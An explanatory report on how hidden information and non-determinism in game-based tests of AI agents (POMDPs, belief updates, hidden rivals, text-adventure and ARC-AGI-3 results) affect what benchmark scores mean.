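# Hidden rooms and hidden rivals in game-based tests of AI agents: partial observability, non-determinism and what the scores mean

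## Background: states, observations, other players and scores

Game-based tests of AI agents measure how well a program pursues a goal over many turns in a simulated world. The agent often sees only a small part of this world at a time and shares it with other characters or players whose aims it does not know. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition platform for agents built on large language models, is a recent example. In its first cycle, 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In one of them, Secret Mafia, each of the six players knows only its own role and the public events. Hidden information makes scores harder to interpret, since an agent can play well and still lose to something it could not see.

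### A game with four rooms

A small invented game illustrates the main ideas. Four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring. The agent starts in A. The key is in B or D, with equal probability, and the exit is in C, opposite the start. On each turn the agent can move to a neighbouring room, take the key if it is in its current room, or wait. It wins if it reaches C with the key within five turns.

A second character walks around the same ring. It is equally likely to start in B, C or D, and after each of the agent's turns it moves to one of the two neighbouring rooms with equal probability. It is also equally likely to be a thief or a wanderer, which is decided at the start. When it walks into a room where the key is lying, a thief takes the key with probability 0.8 and a wanderer with probability 0.2. Neither type gives the key back, and neither can take it from the agent. The agent knows the map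 and these rules but not which type the character is, and it sees the character only when they are in the same room.

The *state* is everything that is true in the game at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. Here it has four parts: the agent's room, the second character's room, the key's location (on the floor of B, on the floor of D, with the agent or with the character) and the character's kind. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 combinations. The *observation* is the part of the state that the game shows the agent on its turn. The agent sees its own room, the key if it is on the floor there or in the agent's hands, and the second character if it is in the same room. There are only 20 different observations. Every game opens with the same one, an empty room A, which fits 18 of the 128 states.

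This condition, in which an observation leaves out part of the state, is called *partial observability*. The second character is a *hidden actor* because it affects the game but the agent can't see its position or goal. In games written in prose, the player may also have to infer what the text leaves out. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas) gives the example of a player who reads about a toaster, a sink, a fridge and an oven, but never the name of the room. It is probably the kitchen, although a utility room may also have a fridge.

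A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action, and it may depend partly on chance. An *episode* is one complete play of the game. The *seed* is the number that fixes the game engine's random draws, so that a designer can repeat them. In the illustration, it determines where the key is, how the coin lands and every step the second character takes. In the grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), each episode starts from a freshly drawn seed that generates the map. At the end of each episode, the four-room game gives a score of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. *MINDGAMES* also gives no reward until the game is over.

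### The game as a decision process

The usual mathematical description of such a game, for one agent, is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the game arrived there. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the model for AI researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, add a time limit and a starting distribution, which gives a tuple of eight parts:

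⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O, H, b₀⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the four-room illustration |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of states | The 128 combinations |
| A | The set of actions | Move clockwise, move anticlockwise, take, wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | If the agent waits, the second character still steps left or right with probability ½ each, and may take the key |
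| R(s, a, s′) | The reward for that transition | 1 for the step that brings the agent into C with the key, otherwise 0 |
| Ω | The set of observations | The 20 possible views |
| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a has led to s′ | 1 for the true description of the agent's room, 0 for any other |
| H | The horizon, or number of turns | 5 |
| b₀ | The probabilities of the starting states | 12 possible starts, each with probability 1/12 |

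A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In the illustration, this expected sum is the probability of winning. The model has had this form for almost three decades, and researchers apply it to language models with little change. For example, *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a language-model agent as acting in a POMDP based on its observation history, without access to the underlying state.

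### Why the last observation is not enough

Suppose the agent walks from A to B, finds no key, and returns to A on its way to D. It now sees an empty room A, exactly as it did at the start. B and D were equally good choices then, but now only D is worth visiting. An agent that chooses its action from the latest observation alone must do the same thing both times, so it keeps moving between B and A until its turns run out. Kaelbling and colleagues warn of such loops and note that choosing actions somewhat randomly helps a little, but that acting well requires memory.

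The full record of past actions and observations is the agent's *history*. In the version of the game Battleship that Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, use as an example, the player learns only whether its last shot hit, and so has to remember where it has already fired. Histories grow with every turn, however, and a POMDP allows a more compact summary. A *belief* is the set of probabilities that an agent, or an ideal reasoner in its place, gives to the possible states. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′:

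b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state the game may have moved to. Multiplying by O removes or discounts the states that do not fit what the agent has just seen, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The second character's position illustrates the formula. Before the first turn, the character is in B, C or D with probability 1/3 each. The agent waits in A and again sees nobody. If the character started in B or D and did not walk into A, it must now be in C. If it started in C, it must now be in B or D. The agent's belief becomes 1/4 for B, 1/2 for C and 1/4 for D. If the agent waits once more and still sees nobody, the same calculation gives 1/3 for each room. The agent has made the same observation three times, but its belief after the second differs from its belief after the first and third.

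Kaelbling and colleagues work through a similar case with four positions in a row, the third of which is the goal. A robot's moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise take it in the opposite direction. The robot first assigns equal probability to the three other positions, then tries twice to move east and doesn't see the goal either time. The probability it assigns to the easternmost position rises from 0.333 to 0.450 and then to 0.736, but never reaches 1 because both moves might have failed.

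An agent that acts on a correct belief can do as well as one that consults its whole history. This result applies to ideal reasoners that know T and O, and a language model does not necessarily compute such a belief. The result gives the standard for judging whether an agent has made good use of what it saw.

A language model on its own retains nothing between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. It receives its history only through the *harness*, the software around the model that feeds it observations, keeps notes and carries out its actions. Some developers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the model and call the model's instructions and memory "scaffolding", while others use it for everything except the model, as this report does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a score for "an agent"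 therefore measures the model and the harness together. For example, if the harness drops the note that B was empty, even a very capable model may walk back into B.

### A second decision-maker

The POMDP above treats the second character as part of the environment, so T covers its steps and thefts along with everything else that happens by chance. If the character makes its own choices, as a person or another language model would, the fuller description is a *partially observable stochastic game*. Each player then has its own actions, observations and reward function, and the transition depends on the actions of all players. With a single player, the game is a POMDP again (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004, *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*).

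Oliehoek and colleagues observe that optimal play is no longer defined once each player has its own goal. If a thief learned that the agent always tries B first, it would do well to head for B, and the agent would then do better to start with D. Theorists instead look for equilibria, which are sets of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own policy. The players also lack a common belief to reason from, because the thief knows that it is a thief and the agent doesn't know this. Bernstein and colleagues therefore extend a player's belief to cover the other players' plans as well as the state.

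A benchmark, however, usually has to produce a number for one agent, and evaluators can return to the simpler model by holding the other players' policies fixed. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that what remains is a POMDP for the one agent, with the other players' histories added to the hidden state, because their next moves depend on what they have seen. The other policies may even be learning algorithms. In a simpler setting, where players choose their actions from the state, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write the step as a weighted average. If σ(c | s) is the probability that the other player chooses action c in state s, the agent faces the transition probabilities

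P^σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c σ(c | s) P(s′ | s, a, c)

To the agent, another player's choices are therefore part of how the world behaves. When the opponent's kind is unknown, averaging over the possible kinds separately at each visit can give the wrong probability. In the illustration, a key in the path of the second character survives one visit with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. If the engine tossed the coin afresh at each visit, the key would survive two visits with probability 0.5² = 0.25. The engine tosses it once per episode, so the correct probability is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.34. Because the character's kind persists, the state has to include it, and the agent can hold a belief about it and revise that belief. Bighashdel and colleagues make the general point that playing against an opponent drawn from a mix of policies gives a POMDP, since the agent cannot observe which policy it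 has met.

The agent's problem is still large after this reduction. Oliehoek and colleagues compare the full calculation to carrying a table with somebody while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain. But the reduction does give us a well-defined question, which is how well this agent does against these particular players.

An agent's choice of actions may depend less on what it observes than the test's designer intends. An *open-loop policy* is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "move to B, take, move to C", which the agent follows regardless of what it observes. In *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), such a policy depends only on the time step. A *closed-loop policy* depends on what the agent observes, as when it heads for D after finding B empty.

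### From episodes to a score

The best closed-loop policy in the four-room illustration is easy to find. The agent goes to B, takes the key if it is there and carries it to C, and otherwise goes straight on to D, takes the key and returns to C. Let q be the probability that the second character takes a key it walks in on. If the key is in B, the character gets it first only by starting in C, stepping into B and taking it, which has probability q/6. If the key is in D, the agent needs until its fourth turn to take it. By then a character that started in C has had two chances to step into D, and one that started elsewhere has had one. The probability of a win is therefore

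½ (1 − q/6) + ½ [⅓ (1 − q/2)² + ⅔ (1 − q/2)]

This comes to about 69 per cent against a thief and 92 per cent against a wanderer, or 81 per cent over both.

Evaluators never see the 81 per cent directly. They run a sample of episodes and report the average as the benchmark score. Ten episodes might well produce seven wins or nine. A model's outputs also vary from run to run, so Anthropic, which calls each attempt at a task a trial, advises running several.

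The first is *reliability*, or how closely the score would repeat if somebody ran the test again. The term comes from educational and psychological testing. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) defines it as the consistency of measurements over repetitions of a procedure. An average can be far more reliable than the episodes in it. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79 per cent of single test runs gave the same verdict under all three seeds, yet models' overall scores under one seed correlated with those under another at 0.98 or higher.

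The second is *interpretability*, which here means how well we can infer from the score which ability the agent has or lacks, not the study of a model's internals. It is close to what test theorists call validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists some of the evidence that would support an interpretation of a score, such as whether the score predicts performance in real use, and whether it correlates with related measures but not with unrelated ones. Running more episodes does not supply this evidence. Over a million plays of the four-room game, the best policy would score almost exactly 81 per cent, and the missing 19 points would still not be due to any fault in the agent's play. The same problem arose in a real competition in *MINDGAMES*, where the rankings in Secret Mafia could reflect an agent's robustness to other players' failures as much as its strategic ability.

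## Rooms the agent cannot sense

To hide part of a game's world, a designer needs an engine that keeps the full state and a function that passes only some of it to the player. Text adventures, in which the player reads descriptions and types short commands, are the simplest example. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates such games for training and testing agents.

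### From the full state to one room's description

TextWorld's engine stores the state as a list of facts. For example, the player and a closed fridge are in the kitchen, and an apple is in the fridge. When the player types "open fridge", the engine looks up the rule for opening things, which requires a closed container in the player's room. If the facts meet this condition, the engine replaces "closed" with "open" and leaves all other facts unchanged. An observation function then selects what the player may know about the current room, and sentence templates turn the selection into a description of the room's exits and visible objects.

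The apple is in the state from the start, but the function leaves out the contents of closed containers, so the agent learns of the apple only by opening the fridge. Commands such as "look" and "inventory" produce more text, but only about the current room and what the player is carrying. The text can also be ambiguous. The game may reply "Taken" whether the player picks up a blue key or a red apple, and its description of a chest may omit whether the chest is locked.

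Other kinds of hiding need only a different selection rule. In a dark room, the function leaves out the contents until the player has a light. Strategy games often use *fog of war*, where the engine shows only what is in the map cells within detection range of the player's units. Cells go dark again when the units move out of range, though some games keep showing what was last seen there, which may be out of date.

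Since the game engine stores every fact, the designer can also reveal the hidden ones to the agent. TextWorld can add to a room's description that the chest is locked and has a red apple inside, or provide the whole state. An evaluator can therefore measure how much hiding these facts lowers an agent's score by running it in the same game with and without them.

A harness can also reveal hidden facts, sometimes unintentionally. In *TALES*, a suite of text-adventure tests, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-8B the kinds of extra information that other benchmarks include in their prompts. The model scored 18 per cent on TextWorld games with a minimal prompt and 39 per cent with a list of the commands that would work at each step. Such a list can reveal a lot about the game's state. If it includes "unlock chest with blue key", for example, the agent no longer has to find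 out which key fits.

### What can happen to a hidden fact

Some hidden facts stay the same until the agent finds them, as the layout of a building and the apple in the fridge usually do. The agent has to explore and remember what it found, but it can rely on that memory for the rest of the episode. Remembering can still be hard for language models. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of text adventures from the 1980s, describes a cliff in the game *Wishbringer* that most models climbed but then struggled to get down. They only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up, which were still in their input.

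Other facts change because of something the agent does elsewhere. A switch in one room may open a door in another, while the text that follows the command doesn't mention the door. The agent must go and look, notice the difference, and connect it with an action it took several turns earlier. Office software can behave in the same way. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that assigns a piece of equipment to an employee. The assignment also changes the equipment's priority in the database, but the software's reply leaves that out, and a later transfer that looks harmless then breaks company policy.

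Third, another character may change the fact while the agent is away, as when the thief in *Zork* carries off objects. An old observation then becomes less reliable with every turn. In the four-room illustration, suppose the agent learns at the start that the key is in D but doesn't go there. The key is still on the floor of D in 92 per cent of games after one turn, 75 per cent after two and 58.5 per cent after four. Without the second character, the key would always be there. An agent in such a world has to re-check what it has seen and judge when another look is worth the turns it takes.

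Finally, a designer can show the places but hide the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, has 25 public games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent has up to seven actions, but nobody tells it what they do or how to win. In principle, the POMDP can represent an unknown rule as a fixed part of the state, like the second character's kind in the four-room illustration. The agent in that illustration knows both possibilities, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has no list of possible rules to assign probabilities to, so it has to invent candidates and test them.

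The harness can greatly affect how well a model does this. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its current theory of the game as a program. The harness checks the program against every past turn and uses it to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one action at a time, stopping as soon as the game does something the program did not predict. The benchmark's score combines the levels completed with the number of actions taken, relative to people playing for the first time. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code, and 99.2 per cent in Schema.

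Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the harness one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The score fell furthest, from 72.9 to 52.4 per cent, when they removed the check that stops a plan after a failed prediction. In one level of the game LS20, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. Without the check, it continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, and ran out of energy at a station it had already used.

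The strongest models now have little trouble with these games. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Smaller models still scored close to zero, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82 per cent in October.

### A crank two rooms away

In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (June 2026), the writer Derek James describes a text adventure he wrote, set in a dungeon with a hidden place and a hidden rule. The game has ten rooms, eight objects that the player can carry and eleven that stay in place. To get out, the player must find three keys and use them on a door in room 3.

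The central puzzle is room 5, which rotates. It has only two openings, and the player can pass between it and a neighbouring room only when an opening lines up with that room's doorway. The crank that turns it is two rooms away, in room 4, and the handle for the crank is in room 2. When the player fits the handle and turns the crank, a grinding sound comes from nearby and a diagram on the wall of room 4 changes. The diagram has a marker at each point of the compass, which is green if that passage is open and red if it is blocked. The player has to leave room 4 to see what has really changed.

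The keys involve further hidden facts. The brass key is in a container outlined in glowing moss that shows only in the dark, so the player must put out the torch to find it. To get the silver key, the player uses a magnifying glass to focus light on a panel. The gold key is in a secret compartment that opens when the player rings a bell nearby.

By June, James had tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8, and all had failed. His harness already gave them a detailed memory, a map and a list of what they were carrying. It also made them state hypotheses, predict which action would provide the best evidence, act, and revise the hypotheses. The agents often thought the diagram itself was the puzzle, or that the crank changed the exits of the room it was in. Those that connected the crank with the rotating room usually misread the compass. A green marker at S meant that room 5 was now open to the room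 south of it, but the agents almost always expected a new south exit from the room they were in. They also seldom looked for changes after turning the crank, and had difficulty linking any they found to what they had done. A few got through the rotating room by luck.

James concluded that the models were poor at connecting causes with effects in another place or at another time. He suggested that training data might contain few examples of this kind of reasoning. Newer models soon did better, as he reports in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* (August 2026). Claude Fable 5 worked out the rotating room in two of three trials but did not finish the dungeon. Claude Opus 5 then completed the whole game in 76 turns, against a minimum of 48.

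The agent reached the solution indirectly. It first guessed that the crank rotated the foyer, room 1, but walked there and found no change. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock between rooms 2 and 3, so it turned the crank again and went to look, noting that the trip would also let it recheck the foyer's north arch. The lock had not changed, but on the way back through the foyer the agent saw that the passage north was open and correctly recorded the crank as the cause. It found the right hypothesis while testing a wrong one because it looked again at a place it had already checked. The agent had more trouble with the magnifying glass, with three wrong hypotheses and seven failed turns.

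The result is good evidence that an agent can now solve this kind of puzzle, and James checked that no hints or solutions had leaked into the agent's input. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because James had been refining the harness since April and made a couple of changes the night before the successful run. By then the harness also included a causal map, a diagram of which actions affect which things, which the agent consulted before each move and updated afterwards. Running Claude Opus 4.8 in the August harness would help to separate the model's effect from the harness's. The success is also a single run, so we can't tell how often Claude Opus 5 would finish the dungeon or whether 76 turns is typical.

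### Classic games as benchmarks

James wrote his own dungeon partly because he worried that models might have seen the solutions to existing games. Most text-adventure benchmarks use existing games despite this risk, because the puzzles are longer and more varied. TextQuests uses 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*. These games can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions. The agent has 500 steps per game and no external tools, but its input includes the full history of the game, which can grow beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads).

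Each model plays once without help and once with Infocom's official hint booklets. Phan and colleagues measure progress by the share of checkpoints, such as solving an essential puzzle, that the agent reaches, because the games' own points often reward exploration instead of progress in the story. The environment saves the game at every step, so the agent can return to any earlier point. The agent therefore loses much less by investigating hidden dangers. It can open a door, die, go back to the moment before and keep the information about what was behind it.

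In results published in 2025, GPT-5 led, reaching 37.8 per cent of checkpoints without clues and 70.0 per cent with them. Claude Opus 4.1 was close behind, at 33.9 and 68.0 per cent. The clues revealed much of the hidden information in the games, and both models made roughly twice as much progress with them. The models still had to keep track of the world, though. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) reports that all the leading models of the time also struggled with the game's maze. Many of the maze's rooms have the same description, so a player has to leave objects behind to tell them apart.

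More recent scores are available for Jericho, a collection of human-written text adventures that also includes *Zork I*. TALES uses 54 of its games, alongside 68 shorter tasks from TextWorld and three other frameworks. The harness is deliberately minimal: it tells the model to finish the game with the highest score and passes text back and forth. The best models now score 100 per cent on the TextWorld games, which take about 14 steps to solve. A solution to a Jericho game takes 87 steps on average, and some take more than 500. Cui and colleagues, in a revision of their work, ran two of the newest models for 500 steps and compared them with walkthroughs, which are written solutions:

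| Average share of the available points in Jericho | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |

The 100-step scores are low partly because even a perfect player would not have finished many of the games by then. With 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra still scores 29 points below the walkthroughs, and more steps would probably not close the whole gap. In 21 games, a walkthrough reached the maximum score within 500 steps but GPT-6 Astra did not in any of its five runs.

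These models also know more about the games than a new player would. On its first step in *Zork I*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". A model that remembers the map does not have to discover it, so part of its score comes from following a remembered plan. Cui and colleagues think that earlier models also had much of this knowledge but fell into loops after a death or another unexpected event, whereas GPT-6 Astra recovers. That ability is useful but different from exploring an unknown place, and they recommend adding newly written games to test exploration.

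Cui and colleagues also use the engine's full record of the state to find what an agent has lost track of. They replay each game and look for commands that refer to an object that never existed, no longer exists, or is in a room the agent has left, and they count cases in which the agent keeps repeating a failed command. The ten models with the highest overall scores made between 4.4 and 9.5 of these errors per game, compared with a median of 32 across all 76 model configurations. Most of the points that the top models miss in Jericho must therefore have other causes. Cui and colleagues point to poor choices about what to try next, which are harder to detect because sensible exploration can look like wasted steps.

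### How far to plan past the known rooms

An agent that has seen only part of a map must decide how much to assume about the rest. Huang, Cao and colleagues (October 2026) compared two approaches in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. A conservative agent relies only on what it has observed, so it plans as far as the next unexplored room, looks around and plans again. An aggressive agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the game rejects an action.

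The study used two games, with 100 problems in each. In Coin Collector, the agent must fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows which room the coin is in, but not how the rooms connect. In the household game, a simplified version of the ALFWorld benchmark, it must move an object from one room to another in a home with five rooms and 15 places to put things. Hidden connections and contents stay the same unless the agent changes them, so an agent can trust anything it has seen. Some agents wrote their plans directly, while others wrote a formal description of the world that a conventional planning program used to work out the actions.

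Both approaches solved a similar share of the problems. In Coin Collector, conservative agents made far fewer failed attempts, while aggressive agents called the language model less often. Aggressive agents made only slightly fewer calls when they had to guess blindly, but about 40 per cent fewer when they received statistics about the layouts, for example that room 3 was west of room 8 in 83 per cent of cases. The household game came with no statistics, but the agents could draw on common sense about where people keep things, and aggressive agents again needed fewer calls. Conservative agents again had fewer failed attempts, except among the agents that wrote formal descriptions of the game, where the aggressive ones had fewer.

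The aggressive agents that wrote formal descriptions often entered a likely connection as though they had seen it, especially when the statistics gave it a high percentage. This is risky even when the statistics are correct. If a plan depends on three independent connections that are each 83 per cent likely, all three exist only 57 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues computed the statistics from the test problems themselves, so they were as accurate as possible, and the study does not measure how much harm wrong ones would do. The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the 40 per cent saving reflects both the extra information and the willingness to act on it.

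The two approaches would score about equally on a benchmark that counts only solved problems, but which one is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where reliable background knowledge is available and errors are easy to undo, such as a wrong click on a familiar website. They recommend conservative planning where errors have serious consequences, as in a laboratory. They also tried a compromise in which the agent starts with aggressive planning and switches to conservative planning after a set number of failures. For agents that wrote their own plans, this reduced failed attempts with hardly any more calls to the model.

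## Characters with hidden goals

In the games that Huang and colleagues used, nothing changed unless the agent changed it. A second character with its own goal can also change the game. It can take a key while the agent is elsewhere, and it can influence what the agent sees and therefore believes.

### What a character can hide

A hidden actor may conceal its presence, position, actions, resources or goal, and games combine these in different ways. The player of *Zork* usually doesn't know where the thief is. In the party game Werewolf, all the players sit at the same table, but a few are secretly werewolves who choose a victim each night. Poker players see every bet but not each other's cards. As Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) explains, a model therefore has to infer its opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles. In the board game Diplomacy, everyone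 can see every army, and players hide only their private conversations and their intentions. The second character in the four-room illustration hides its position, actions and goal, but the agent knows it exists.

An agent may miss a rival's goal even when the rival is in plain view. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent playing the strategy game Civilization, which has several routes to victory. By the middle of the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map and was close to a diplomatic win. But French culture had spread to every city over about a hundred turns, and the agent noticed too late to stop it peacefully. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse, but France still won. We can't tell from the loss alone whether the agent lacked access to the information or had access and didn't look.

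A hidden goal is harder to deal with than a hidden object. Searching for an apple in a closed fridge doesn't change whether it is there, but a character can respond to what the agent does, for example by heading for one place after seeing the agent walk towards another. It can also act in ways meant to mislead the agent, or change its behaviour so that a rule that predicted it well for ten turns fails on the eleventh.

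### Types

The standard mathematical treatment of hidden goals comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68). If two players don't know each other's goals, what each should do depends on what it believes about the other's goal, what it believes the other believes about its own goal, and so on without end. Harsanyi gathered everything private to a player, including its goal and its knowledge, into one variable, the player's *type*. Chance draws the types at the start from a distribution that all players know, and each player learns only its own type. The other players can then assign a probability to an unknown goal, as they would to a card dealt face down.

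In the four-room illustration, the second character's type is "thief" or "wanderer", each with probability ½. The agent has only one type because everybody knows it wants to reach C with the key.

A player's type affects what it does, so its actions are evidence about its type. If π(a | θ) is the probability that a character of type θ takes action a, an observer who sees a can revise its belief with Bayes' rule:

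P(θ | a) = π(a | θ) P(θ) ÷ Σ_θ′ π(a | θ′) P(θ′)

The observer therefore needs to know how likely each type was at the start and how each type behaves. Designers can announce the starting probabilities, but each type's behavior is much harder to know, especially when the character has a reason to disguise itself.

### What a missing lamp reveals

Suppose the four-room illustration also contains a lamp, in room A. The agent doesn't need it, but it can learn from what happens to it. A thief takes a lamp it passes with probability 0.8 and a wanderer with probability 0.1. The agent waits in A while the second character walks in and out again. If the lamp is gone, the probability that the character is a thief is

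(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If the lamp is still there, it is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

A thief is also more likely to take the key, so the lamp helps predict whether the key will still be there later. The chance that a key in the character's path survives the next visit starts at 50 per cent, falls to 27 per cent if the lamp has gone and rises to 69 per cent if the lamp remains. An agent that could either fetch the key now or do something else first should hurry if the lamp has gone, and can wait with less risk if it remains.

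A character's goal is harder to infer when the agent can't tell whether the character came by. Suppose the agent was out of the room and there was an even chance that the character came in. A missing lamp still gives a probability of 0.89 that the character is a thief, because only the character could have taken it. But if the lamp is still there, the probability is now 0.39 instead of 0.18, since the character may not have come in at all.

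All these figures hold only if a thief behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Suppose instead the thief cares mostly about the key, knows the agent is watching, and leaves the lamp on purpose. An agent that expects thieves to take lamps will still calculate a probability of 0.18. But every thief now leaves the lamp, as do nine wanderers in ten, so the correct probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 0.53. The agent calculates a 69 per cent chance that the key will survive the next visit, when the true chance is 48 per cent.

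Watching for longer makes the mistake worse, because the agent applies Bayes' rule correctly each time but with the wrong π. If the character passes the lamp three times without taking it, the agent's probability that the character is a thief falls to 1 per cent, while the correct probability rises to 58 per cent.

An agent that allows for the trick can still be fooled. If all thieves leave the lamp, then a missing lamp proves that the character is a wanderer. A thief that expects the agent to reason this way can take the lamp to look harmless. Its safest disguise is to take the lamp exactly as often as a wanderer would, one time in ten. The agent's belief then stays at one half whether or not the lamp is missing.

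### Beliefs about beliefs

To choose well here, the agent needs to estimate what the thief believes about it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the POMDP to allow this. In their *interactive POMDP*, the agent's belief covers pairs of a world state and a model of the other player. The model may include that player's goal, what it can observe and its current belief.

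Updating such a belief takes more work than in an ordinary POMDP. For each possible model of the other player, the agent predicts that player's action and combines it with its own to predict the next state. It then works out what the other player would have observed and how that player's belief would have changed. Finally, it weights each possibility by how well it fits the agent's own observations.

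An agent's model of another player can include that player's model of the agent, which can include a further model of the player, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a chosen level. In the lamp example, a level-0 thief ignores what the agent may infer and takes the lamp with probability 0.8. A level-1 agent expects such a thief, so if the lamp remains, it calculates a 0.18 probability that the other player is a thief. A level-2 thief expects the agent to reason this way and leaves the lamp. A level-3 agent expects the thief to do so and calculates a probability of 0.53.

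Thinking further ahead helps only if the opponent does so too. A level-3 agent that meets a level-0 thief will see the lamp disappear and wrongly conclude that the character is a wanderer. An agent can guard against this mistake by spreading its belief over several kinds of thief. If half of all thieves leave the lamp deliberately and half act as before, the probability that the character is a thief is 0.80 when the lamp is gone and 0.40 when it remains, so the lamp is still informative. But the amount of computation grows quickly with the level. With M models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

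Like the ordinary POMDP, the framework describes ideal reasoning. It also helps in comparing game designs, because they differ in how much the other characters consider the agent's beliefs.

### Thieves and pirates that follow a script

The thief in *Zork* is a scripted character who carries a large bag, wanders around the dungeon and steals for pleasure. The game's code moves him through the rooms in a fixed order, regardless of the passages between them. One contributor to the forum thread *Let's play Zork + Colossal Cave Adventure* was surprised to find this in the source code, having been convinced while playing that the thief had to use the same passages as the player. An agent with that belief might guard a corridor that the thief doesn't need to use.

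The code lets the thief rob only rooms that the player has already visited, so he never spoils a part of the game that the player hasn't reached. He takes each treasure in them with probability 0.75, much like the thief in the illustration, and sometimes picks up worthless things that he later drops elsewhere. If he meets the player, he may steal what the player is carrying or start a fight.

Other scripts produce different hidden actors. The pirate in *Colossal Cave Adventure*, an older game, walks through the ordinary passages more or less at random, but doesn't return to the room it has just left unless there is no other way out. *Answer to Exercise 34*, a programming exercise for writers of text adventures, has a simplified thief that steals nothing and moves through a randomly chosen exit about one turn in three. In the four-room ring, the pirate's rule would keep the second character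 moving around the ring in one direction, so an agent that once learned the character's room and direction would know where it was for the rest of the game. Under the exercise's rule, the character would usually stay where it was, so a recent sighting would be a good guide to its position. An agent that knows only that "a thief moves around" can't tell which rule to use to predict the character's position.

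*Zork*'s thief also complicates the maze, because he can carry off the objects that players leave there as markers. If a marker disappears, an agent that has forgotten about the thief may conclude that it is in a new room. In *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026), chatbots from around the start of 2026 played *Zork I* with up to 500 moves per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 75 out of 350 points. In the maze, it planned to mark its path by dropping items, and in one run it dropped its lantern and later entered a dark area without a light. This was a planning error that did not involve the thief.

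A scripted character's behavior is easy to repeat. Microsoft Research's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents* explains that Jericho can fix the game's seed so that the same commands always have the same results. The thief is less realistic, though, because he never leaves a treasure in place to win the player's trust. Models may also know his habits from walkthroughs, in which case surviving him is weak evidence that they can infer a hidden goal.

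### Scripted opponents and scripted trust

A scripted opponent also follows fixed rules, but its goal conflicts with the agent's. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each language model has one hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft against a roster of programs written by people. StarCraft has fog of war, so a player has to scout to learn whether an opponent is preparing an early attack or building up its economy. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs overall, but they won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest human-written ones.

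The models could play practice games during the hour, and the best predictor of a model's score was how many it played against the seven strongest programs on the roster. One likely reason is that a fixed opponent plays the same way in practice and in the test, so studying it helps. But models that program well may also finish sooner and have more time to practise. In these games, a model knows its opponent's goal from the start, and only the opponent's plan is hidden.

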